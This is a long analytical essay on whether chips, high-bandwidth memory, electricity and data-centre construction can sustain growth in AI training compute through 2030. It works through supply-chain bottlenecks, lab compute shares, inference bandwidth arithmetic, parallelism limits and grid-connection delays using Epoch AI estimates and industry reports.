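Developers can also increase the computation in a training run without adding chips. Epoch AI found in 2024 that notable runs had become about 20% longer each year since 2010. That growth can't last indefinitely, because a run that takes more than a year ties up chips while better training methods appear. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the operations the same hardware can perform, but a developer can make that switch only once.

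Growth rates for new chips also differ from those for all chips in use. The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but You estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. The stock grew faster because it was still small compared with the rise in sales that began in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

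One buyer can also grow faster than the market by taking a larger share of it. A lab can rent a growing fraction of the world's chips, and it can move chips to a training run from experiments or from serving users. This is how OpenAI could quadruple its computing power in a year when the world's tripled. A company can likewise expand its staff much faster than the number of qualified people grows. Compute spending still rises faster than staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At the rates above, compute spending per employee increases by about a third each year at Anthropic and by about three quarters at OpenAI.

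### Does the slowest input set the pace?

It may seem that none of this can matter for long, since a data centre with chips and no electricity computes nothing. A teaching calculator for a Stanford course turns that idea into a formula. It assigns each part of the supply chain a yearly growth rate and sets the growth of the total supply equal to the lowest:

```
chips 45%, memory bandwidth 28%, energy 15%, network 35%
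supply growth = min(45%, 28%, 15%, 35%) = 15%
```

Demand in the calculator grows by 310% a year, and supply growth falls short of that by 295 percentage points. The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that the inputs are not really independent. The formula is still worth examining because many arguments that energy will soon stop AI growth use the same reasoning.

One problem is that the rates measure different things. The 28% for memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory feeds data to a chip, describes improvement from one generation of chips to the next, but developers can also get more bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total memory bandwidth across all chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. The demand figure is also a problem because the calculator describes it as growth in operations actually consumed. Its 310% growth is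 a 4.1-fold increase, the same as the long-run trend in training compute. AI developers can only consume operations that chips supply, so the supply to them must have kept up.

The more important fault is that the formula ignores how little of each input AI uses at the start. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for American data centres show the effect, using the same 15% growth as the calculator. Total capacity was about 40 GW, of which AI used only about 3 GW. Suppose that the total grows by 15% a year until 2030 and other uses grow by 8%:

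```
                2024      2030
all uses        40 GW     90 GW
other uses      37 GW     60 GW
left for AI      3 GW     30 GW
```

The power available to AI grows tenfold in six years, or by 47% a year, although the total grows by only 15%. Epoch AI found that, over the long run, chips have performed 28% more operations per watt each year. If that trend continues, the computing power that this electricity can support grows almost 1.9-fold a year (1.47 × 1.28). It can grow faster if AI companies outbid other users for electricity or get new power stations built.

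AI's share of other inputs was similarly small. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s projected for 2024 would occupy only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. But developers can take much less from other users when an input is specific to AI. For example, most of the capacity for packaging advanced chips with their memory already went to AI in 2024.

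The share of electricity that AI would need also depends on the country. An AI industry using 30 GW would take about 6% of average US electricity output. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the same 30 GW would take around 25% of supply in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

The calculator's rule becomes correct once AI uses nearly all of an input and nothing can replace it. Apart from gains in efficiency, AI's use of that input can then increase each year only by the amount suppliers add. How soon AI reaches that point depends on its current share of the input and how much faster its use is growing than the total.

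### How long a growing share can last

Suppose that a group of labs uses a share s of the world's computing power, that its own computing power grows by a factor g each year, and that the world's grows by a factor w. The group's share is then multiplied by g/w each year, and the time until it reaches some larger share S is

```
share after t years = s × (g/w)^t
t = ln(S/s) / ln(g/w)
```

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20% share of the world's computing power. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, g/w is 4/3. Their share then doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 80% after ln(4)/ln(4/3), or about 4.8 years.

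Is 20% the right place to start? Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the end of 2025 are as follows.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

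By then, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes about three months, as You assumed, 16 million were in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together then used 18% of the world's computing power, and all five labs used 38%. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were in operation, and the shares were 24% and 51%. The rest went to other uses, such as recommending posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers and smaller developers, and working on models for images, biology and robots.

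The growth rates matter more than the exact starting share:

| Yearly growth of the labs and of the world | From 20% to 80% | From 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3× and 2.5× | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 4× and 3× | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 4× and 2.5× | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

The bottom row shows what would happen if growth in the world's stock settled at the current growth rate of chip sales while the leading labs kept quadrupling theirs. Starting with a quarter of the share, 5%, would only double the time two labs take to reach 80% in the middle case, to 9.6 years.

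These are upper limits on how long the labs can outgrow the market, because the labs have to outbid other users for chips. As their share grows, they have to outbid users who value the chips more. You reports that the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026 and thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

Once the labs use most of the world's chips, their computing power can no longer grow faster than the whole industry's for long. If computing power per dollar rises 30% a year, labs that still wanted to quadruple their computing power annually would have to roughly triple their spending on chips and data centres each year. You expects AI capital expenditure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would have to become $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. He thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

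The labs would not stop suddenly if chip sales stopped rising, because old chips would keep working. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time and then stayed level, the stock of chips would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Developers could also keep training new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

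### The largest run possible by 2030

A growth rate alone is not enough to predict when an input will run short, because that also depends on how much of the input will be available at a given date and how large a training run that amount would support. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a model would each allow in 2030, and took the smallest result as the limit. The Stanford calculator also looks for a minimum, but it compares growth rates instead of amounts. In Epoch AI's method, an input that grows slowly need not limit the run if there is plenty of it to begin with.

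For power and chips, the researchers projected total supply from manufacturers' plans, utilities' forecasts and past trends. They then estimated how much of it one developer could use for a single training run, and converted that amount to operations by assuming more efficient chips and a run of two to nine months. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they gave each one a range and simulated many combinations in which related inputs, such as growth in chip production and growth in power, tended to rise and fall together.

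The researchers estimated that the best-supplied company could devote about 8 GW to one training run. They assumed that it would have a third of the 30 GW for American AI data centres in the example above and could use 80% of its share for the run. They then estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that growth of about 4× a year would reach by 2030. Meta had recently trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s with 27 MW of power. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as many operations, but the researchers expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

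| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not a purchased input | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The ranges are 80% intervals. The range for data is the widest because the value of images and video is so uncertain. Latency is the time signals take to pass between chips and through the layers of a model. It matters because developers feed in training text in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next begins. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them than from smaller ones. A huge run therefore needs many steps in sequence,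 and adding chips cannot shorten it enough.

The researchers concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. They expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which is also roughly the ratio between GPT-4's and GPT-2's. They estimated only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* also found that each obstacle it examined could probably be overcome, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*.

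Chip supply has since grown at a rate in the upper half of the study's projected range. The researchers expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and new chips to be 44% faster each year, so new computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5-fold a year.

Their central assumption, that one training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, was probably too high. OpenAI, the largest user among the five labs, had about 11% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. It used only about half of that for research and training, and in 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments. If final training runs get at most half of research and training compute, they use less than 3% of the world's stock.

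Even so, the supply of chips alone need not prevent the run. Performing 2 × 10^29 FLOP in six months, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, takes about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the run uses 2.7% of the world's stock, that stock has to reach about 600 million, 37 times the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. At growth of 2.5× to 3× a year, it would reach that size during 2029. A developer willing to interrupt its experiments could do the run earlier. But the chips would probably not all be in one place. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 could perform only about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in six months.

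Power has also grown faster than the study's central projection. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW. The study had projected 30 GW in 2030, though for the United States alone. According to You, OpenAI's internal forecast is for more than 10 GW of capacity in 2027, while the study expected the best-supplied developer's largest training run to use 8 GW in 2030. This comparison is also loose, because OpenAI will use much of its capacity to serve users.

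At late-2025 energy efficiency and current building costs, 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 17 GW and cost around $660 billion. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year for four years, the cost falls to about $230 billion, in line with the study's estimate of hundreds of billions. If energy efficiency improves at its long-run rate of 28% a year over the same period, the power needed falls to about 6.5 GW.

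A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. To reach that size in the five and a half years from July 2025 to the end of 2030, training compute must grow about 3× a year, well below the historical 5×. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4 by the end of 2026, it must grow 4.5× a year over the remaining four years. Outsiders cannot tell which rate applies, because developers no longer disclose the size of most runs.

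Growth of 3× a year is still faster than the 2.5× growth in new chip capacity, so the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to increase 2.7-fold over five and a half years. Grok 4's training would have occupied 1% to 2% of the world's AI chips if it ran for 100 days using 16-bit numbers, so the 2030 run would take roughly 3% to 5%. If training compute instead kept growing fivefold a year, the share would increase 45-fold, and the 2030 run would take between about half and nearly all of the world's AI chips.

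## Can enough chips and memory be made, and can one training run use them?

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need less than 3% of the world's AI chips only if chipmakers first expanded the stock about 37-fold from its level at the end of 2025. That growth depends on a series of factories, and a shortage at any stage delays the finished machines. Even with enough chips, a single run is hard to scale because chips spend more time exchanging data as more of them share the work.

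### From silicon wafer to rack

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and passes through several specialised plants. Very few companies can do the work at most of these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the patterns of transistors onto wafers with ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines |
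| Wafer processing | A plant called a fab turns the printed layers into processors | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Fabs make memory chips, then stack and connect them | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | A factory mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections | TSMC |
| Rack assembly | Manufacturers install the packages in servers with cooling, power and network links | Foxconn, Quanta and others |

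In 2024, Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production. TSMC then set out to double its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Processor wafers were less of a problem because AI chips took up only a small part of TSMC's advanced production lines.

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $46.7 billion, 50% more than a year earlier, according to a German market report, *OpenAI sorgt für Unruhe bei Aktien von Intel, Marvell, Micron, Arm*. Revenue is only a rough guide to output, since it reflects prices and includes chips for phones. Still, 50% is far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of new AI chips. Computing power can grow faster than TSMC's sales if AI chips take a larger share of its wafers and newer designs do more arithmetic per wafer. Once AI chips occupy most of the advanced lines, their share can't rise much further,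 and growth depends more on new fabs, which take years to build. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

At the last stage, suppliers now deliver whole racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips and 21,000 of the newer GB300, each with 72 chips. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The optical parts needed to connect the racks are also scarce. Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (2026) reports that the head of Coherent, which makes such parts, said its production for 2027 was nearly sold out and customers were booking 2028.

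The main supply bottleneck can change from year to year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that memory, server assembly, data-centre capacity and occasionally some other component had each held the company back at different times, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026).

### Why memory is the tightest part

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips, the same type of memory that phones and computers use to run programs, so manufacturers can shift wafers from one product to the other. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each gigabyte added for AI by shifting wafers therefore leaves about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for everything else.

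Memory has become the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it accounted for nearly two-thirds of spending on components. At that share, a 45% rise in memory prices would raise component costs by 30%. If chip sellers raised their prices by the same proportion, that would cancel a typical year's improvement in computing power per dollar.

The price of ordinary memory has already risen by more than that. Altman guessed that DRAM prices had gone up five to seven times, though he said he didn't know the exact figure. The Tom's Guide article *Sam Altman says your laptop RAM is a 'terrible allocation'* puts the retail price of a 32-gigabyte kit at $500 in October 2026, up from $400 in April. In September, the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of the year, according to Infobae.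 IDC, another market-research firm, expected computer shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026 and average computer prices to rise by 17%. AI companies can keep outbidding other users for memory, as for electricity, only while those users still get a substantial share of the supply.

Much of the future memory supply already has buyers. Micron told investors that customers had committed to more than 75% of its shipments for fiscal 2027, and that it could not say when supply and demand would balance. Samsung and SK Hynix have reserved much of their output under long-term agreements with cloud companies and projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. New plants will add supply only slowly. Micron began building a memory fab in Idaho in 2023 and, at the end of 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027.

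SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Intel expects it to last at least through 2027, and IDC expected no relief before the end of that year. SK Hynix's date deserves some caution, because a memory manufacturer gains when customers believe they must sign long contracts now. But memory manufacturers also have good reason to expand slowly, which could prolong the shortage. Their industry has repeatedly built too much during booms, most recently before the large losses of 2023.

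### Orders that suppliers may count twice

Altman has given a reason to think that parts of the chip industry are heading for another glut. At a Semafor event on 16 November 2026, he said that many companies now make AI chips and expect to sell most of them to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Duprey quotes him as saying that the chipmakers are all "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips".

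Having several chip designers can make their suppliers overestimate demand. For a long time the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, Altman said in remarks reported by 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026). Companies planning wafer capacity could get a rough idea of total demand by asking the labs how much they expected to buy. Suppose instead that the labs want 10 million chips and three designers each expect to sell them 6 million. The designers then ask for enough wafers, packaging and memory to make 18 million chips, 80% more than the labs want.

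The labs have several overlapping suppliers. Nvidia has described an OpenAI commitment amounting to about 12 GW of equipment through 2030. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced plans for 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, and 10 GW of its own chips, developed with Broadcom. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled the first of its own chips, an inference chip called Jalapeño, in June 2026. AMD also counts Anthropic among the first users of its newest racks, and it expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

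None of this proves that suppliers have overbuilt. OpenAI may want all 28 GW, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says that demand exceeds supply. Altman expects demand for computing to keep growing in the long run and doubts only that supply will match it over shorter periods. He negotiates with these suppliers, so he may benefit from weakening their confidence. But a buyer who wanted cheap chips would have just as much reason to let them overbuild.

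A glut of processors could also coincide with a shortage of memory. If designers reserve wafers for 18 million processors but memory manufacturers can equip only 8 million, the other 10 million cannot be used, and the labs still get fewer chips than they want. Double counting makes this mismatch more likely because it makes it harder for manufacturers to tell how much memory they need to build.

### Arithmetic and data movement inside one machine

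Unequal growth also affects the speed of a finished machine. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. It can fetch the next numbers while working on the current ones, so the slower of the two activities determines the total time:

```
time = the larger of   operations / arithmetic speed
                 and   bytes moved / memory bandwidth
```

Epoch AI used this rule to estimate how quickly a GB200 rack can run Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and caches intermediate results for every token. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters and the cache again for each token.

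At half a byte each, the parameters occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens requires about 870 milliseconds of fetching. A provider can serve many users together and fetch the parameters once for all of them. Each user has a separate cache, however, which adds about half a millisecond per answer. The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user if the input has 8,000 tokens. For B users served together, the times in milliseconds are

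```
moving data:   869 + 0.5 × B
arithmetic:          1.5 × B
```

With one user, the rack takes about 870 milliseconds to move data and 1.5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The two times become equal at about 870 users. These formulas assume that the provider uses spare arithmetic capacity during decoding to process the next users' inputs.

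The GB300 rack does 50% more arithmetic per second than the GB200 but has the same memory bandwidth. If the arithmetic time falls by a third and the other times don't change, the formulas give these results.

| Users served together | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.97 seconds | 0.97 seconds | none |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 1.30 seconds | almost none |
| 1,300 | 1.95 seconds | 1.52 seconds | 28% |
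| 1,740 | 2.61 seconds | 1.74 seconds | 50% |

To get the full benefit of the faster chips, a provider must serve twice as many users at once, which makes each user wait longer for an answer. Even that benefit is slightly overstated, because Epoch AI lists the 50% improvement for 4-bit arithmetic, and part of the work uses 8-bit numbers.

Long inputs need more bandwidth because the cache grows with the text. At 8,000 tokens it takes up about 280 megabytes per user, and at 128,000 tokens about 4.5 gigabytes. Over a 1,000-token answer, fetching the larger cache for every token takes almost 8 milliseconds in total per user, instead of half a millisecond for the smaller one. Serving more users together doesn't reduce the time per user, since each has a separate cache. With only about 110 users at 128,000 tokens, the rack spends as much time fetching caches as fetching parameters.

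Arithmetic also increases with long inputs, and during prefill it increases faster than data movement, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic becomes the limit at 870 users when the input is 8,000 tokens, but at 130 users when it is 25,000. This assumes that the model reprocesses the whole input for each request. But a programming agent sends many requests that repeat most of the previous input, and providers can save the cache between them. They then avoid most of the prefill arithmetic but still have to fetch the cache for every new token, so bandwidth is often the main limit for agents.

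Whichever limit applies, long inputs greatly reduce what the hardware can produce. Epoch AI estimated the combined output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 if every one of them ran Kimi K2.6:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The input in the last row is 16 times as long as in the first, and the output is one-fortieth as large. These totals allow for practical losses. In 111 measured runs of a closely related model, the chips achieved about 65% of their nominal arithmetic speed and 30% of their nominal bandwidth.

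Developers can reduce the need for bandwidth by doing more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in compressed form, which greatly reduces data movement but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the part of the model that uses the cache. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the chips fetch the large model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. This makes decoding about three times as fast and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

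Across all the world's AI chips, bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic, at 4.1× a year compared with 3.4×. If both trends continue, arithmetic will eventually become the main limit on serving users, even for long inputs. Arithmetic grew faster than bandwidth from GB200 to GB300, but one product generation is weak evidence about the whole stock of chips.

### Dividing one model among many chips

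Training resembles prefill more than decoding. The model processes millions of tokens together, so the chips can do a lot of arithmetic each time they fetch the parameters. The difficulty arises when a developer divides the work among so many chips that each has little left to do. There are four common ways to divide it:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different parts of a batch. After every batch, they combine the adjustments that each group has calculated.
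- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within each layer and exchange partial results before the next layer can begin.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along. Some chips sit idle while the first results reach the end of the line.
- In expert parallelism, chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and each token travels to the chips that hold its experts.

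Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square tables with n rows takes about n^3 multiplications, but the chip only has to move about 3n^2 numbers. If eight chips share the task and each handles blocks half as wide, each chip does an eighth of the multiplications, (n/2)^3, but still moves a quarter of the numbers, 3(n/2)^2. If the developer keeps dividing the work, the chips eventually spend most of their time waiting for data.

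In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) combined all four methods in a mathematical model of a simplified neural network to calculate how large a three-month training run could get. With H100 chips and the methods of the time, data movement began to reduce utilisation above about 10^28 FLOP. Communication delays made runs above about 10^31 FLOP impossible at any utilisation. They call this limit the latency wall, and it falls within the range that Epoch AI estimated for latency.

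The first threshold is only 20 times larger than Grok 4's training run, and the 2030 run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 20 times larger than that threshold. By this analysis, the 2030 run is possible but wasteful. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, finishing it in six months would take 32 million H100-equivalents instead of 16 million. But better hardware can raise the threshold. A GB200 rack has fast links among 72 chips, compared with eight in a standard H100 server, so more of the traffic can use fast connections.

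### Why the size of a batch matters

In each step of training, the chips process one batch of text. Since the steps have to follow one another, the number of training tokens and the batch size determine how much time each step may take:

```
steps = training tokens / batch size
time per step = length of the run / steps
```

According to the refitted loss formula, the best use of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is a model with about 50 trillion parameters trained on 670 trillion tokens. If the run lasts six months, the time available for each training step depends on the batch size, as follows.

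| Tokens in each batch | Number of steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (the most used for Llama 3.1 405B) | 42 million | 0.4 seconds |
| 63 million (the most used for DeepSeek-V3) | 11 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 250 million | 2.7 million | 5.9 seconds |

During each step, signals must pass through every layer of the model and back. If the model had 200 layers and each caused a delay of 0.1 milliseconds in each direction, the delays would add up to 0.04 seconds, well within a 1.5-second step. With a hundred times as much compute, however, the optimal amount of training text would be 9.4 times as large, leaving only 0.16 seconds per step at the same batch size. The model would probably also have more layers and occupy far more chips.

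Larger batches would postpone the problem, but with diminishing returns, because a batch only gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and extra text stops helping once that estimate has little noise left. Kaplan and colleagues described the trade-off with a critical batch size, B_crit:

```
steps needed  = minimum steps  × (1 + B_crit/B)
tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit)
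```

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. If the batch is ten times larger, the number of steps falls to 1.1 times the minimum, but the run needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and so 11 times the minimum compute. Once developers have reached the critical size, larger batches can therefore reduce the number of steps by less than half, and a reduction close to that limit requires much more compute.

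Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows as loss falls, but nobody has measured it for a 50-trillion-parameter model. This is the main uncertainty in the ceiling, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concluded that much larger runs would be possible if batches could grow faster. Models with fewer, wider layers would also allow larger runs, if they learn as well as deeper ones.

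### Training at several sites

The largest planned sites are too small for the 2030 run, so a developer may have to connect several. In ordinary data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model and shares its adjustments after every step. For a model with 50 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a site would send 0.8 petabits and receive the same amount. A connection of 4 petabits per second would take about 0.2 seconds in each direction. Distance adds little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The exchange is therefore feasible in the 1.5 seconds available per step.

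Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second, which it considered in line with existing trends, would support training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It therefore expected developers to have more trouble finding electricity than connecting their sites.

Developers have already trained large models across several data centres. Google probably did this for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had done so for GPT-4.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training jobs. The companies have not published enough to show how much utilisation they lose over such distances.

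Smaller projects have published more detail. They often reduce data traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the copies. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s on three continents. It combined the copies every 100 steps and reported that the chips spent 83% of the time computing. But the run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, some 8,000 times less than Grok 4. At a larger scale, the copies may diverge too much between combinations, and a developer would then have to combine them more often or accept a worse model.

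## Can electricity, buildings and skilled trades keep up?

AI chips arrive about half a year after they are ordered, while the building and the electricity they need usually take several times as long. Utilities, regulators, equipment makers and building contractors all have to finish their part before a site can open.

### From empty land to a working site

A developer starts by securing land, applying for building and environmental permits, and asking a utility for power. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the extra load and may have to build new lines. The developer can instead generate power on site, usually by burning gas. Transformers reduce the supply's high voltage, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) distributes the current and cuts it off in a fault. Once the shell of the building is up, electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling systems.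 In the last step, commissioning, engineers test everything under load.

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Permits | months, or longer if residents or regulators object |
| Grid connection | 1–2 years, but 7–10 years in some cities |
| New gas turbines or a large power plant | 2–4 years |
| Transformers and switchgear | over 1 year, and 3–5 years for some parts |
| Construction | 12–18 months, or up to 2 years for the largest sites |
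| Chips | about 6 months |

The usual time for a grid connection comes from a survey of 400 professionals by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, reported in UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*. Nearly a third of respondents said that a connection took more than two years. Most of the equipment figures come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), which adds that a project can take more than four years from the purchase of land to delivery. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on these projects.

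Many of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one determines when the site opens. Suppose a developer plans to open a one-gigawatt site in two years, but the grid connection takes eight months longer than the utility promised.

| Work | Starts | Planned end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | month 0 | month 6 | month 6 |
| Grid connection | month 0 | month 22 | month 30 |
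| Transformers and switchgear | month 6 | month 20 | month 20 |
| Construction | month 6 | month 22 | month 22 |
| Chip delivery | month 16 | month 22 | month 22 |
| Commissioning | after all other steps | month 24 | month 32 |

The chips arrive on time and then sit unused for ten months instead of two. In Epoch AI's cost model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.66 billion a month before it uses any electricity, so the extra eight months waste roughly $5 billion. Finishing the building early would not help. The developer also cannot easily postpone the chips, because buyers must reserve scarce memory and processors long in advance.

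Delays can also accumulate inside the building, as they did at a site in New Jersey. In March 2025, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 50 megawatts (MW) by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries caused a two-month delay, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than building the shell. By mid-December only about 25 MW had power, and the first 50 MW were probably complete in January or February 2026. Even so, ten or eleven months was very fast by industry standards.

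### The power needed and the power on offer

The largest training run in 2030 will probably need 4 to 16 GW, according to *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. (A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, at about 6 GW, would be near the lower end.) The white paper starts from growth in training compute of 4× to 5× a year and divides it by two factors that reduce the need for power. The best AI chips perform 40% more operations per watt each year, and longer runs spread the work over more time. If compute grows 4.5× and runs become 15% longer each year, then

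```
growth in power = 4.5 / (1.40 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8× a year
```

The forecast therefore already allows for more efficient chips, which weakens an argument by Todd Buchholz, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*. He argues that each unit of intelligence will keep requiring less land, electricity and equipment, as it has throughout the history of computing. It probably will, but developers have increased the number of operations faster than chips have become more efficient.

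Training several models, running experiments and serving users together take much more power than a single training run. Epoch AI and EPRI considered it plausible that AI capacity would exceed 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with over 50 GW of it in the United States, up from an estimated level of about 5 GW there when they wrote. They did not model whether suppliers could provide that much capacity.

Electricity supply to data centres is already growing quickly in the main American markets. According to forecasts in S&P Global (2026), data centres in Virginia will need 16.6 GW from utilities in 2026, 28% more than the year before, and those in Texas will need 13.5 GW, 36% more. The combined increase is about 7 GW in one year, although this includes data centres not used for AI.

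Developers have announced far more data centre capacity than they are likely to build. Rystad Energy counts 300 GW of American capacity announced for 2027 to 2030 and forecasts that 121 GW will open, according to its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). That would be more than enough for the 50 GW of AI capacity, if other uses did not take most of it. Another research firm, Wood Mackenzie, counts a pipeline of 331 GW, with about 40% of projects under active development, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*. About 53% of the projects have passed the permitting stage, but they account for only 32% of the capacity, so they are on average less than half as large as the rest.

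Equipment makers will struggle to supply even the realistic projects on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold three to four years of production on their main lines. Large transformers cannot leave the factory without special bushings, insulated fittings that carry current into the device that adjusts the voltage. One manufacturer now quotes a wait of three to five years for these bushings. New production lines take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

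### The pause in Texas

By April 2026, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, over 87% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 GW of the requests are for data centres that nobody will build, because until recently it cost developers little to apply. A new law requires developers to prove control of the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their supply when power is short.

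In August, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, stopped approving new connections for large data centres. It must deliver an audit report by 10 December, which the state's utility regulator will consider a week later. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from 19 January 2027.

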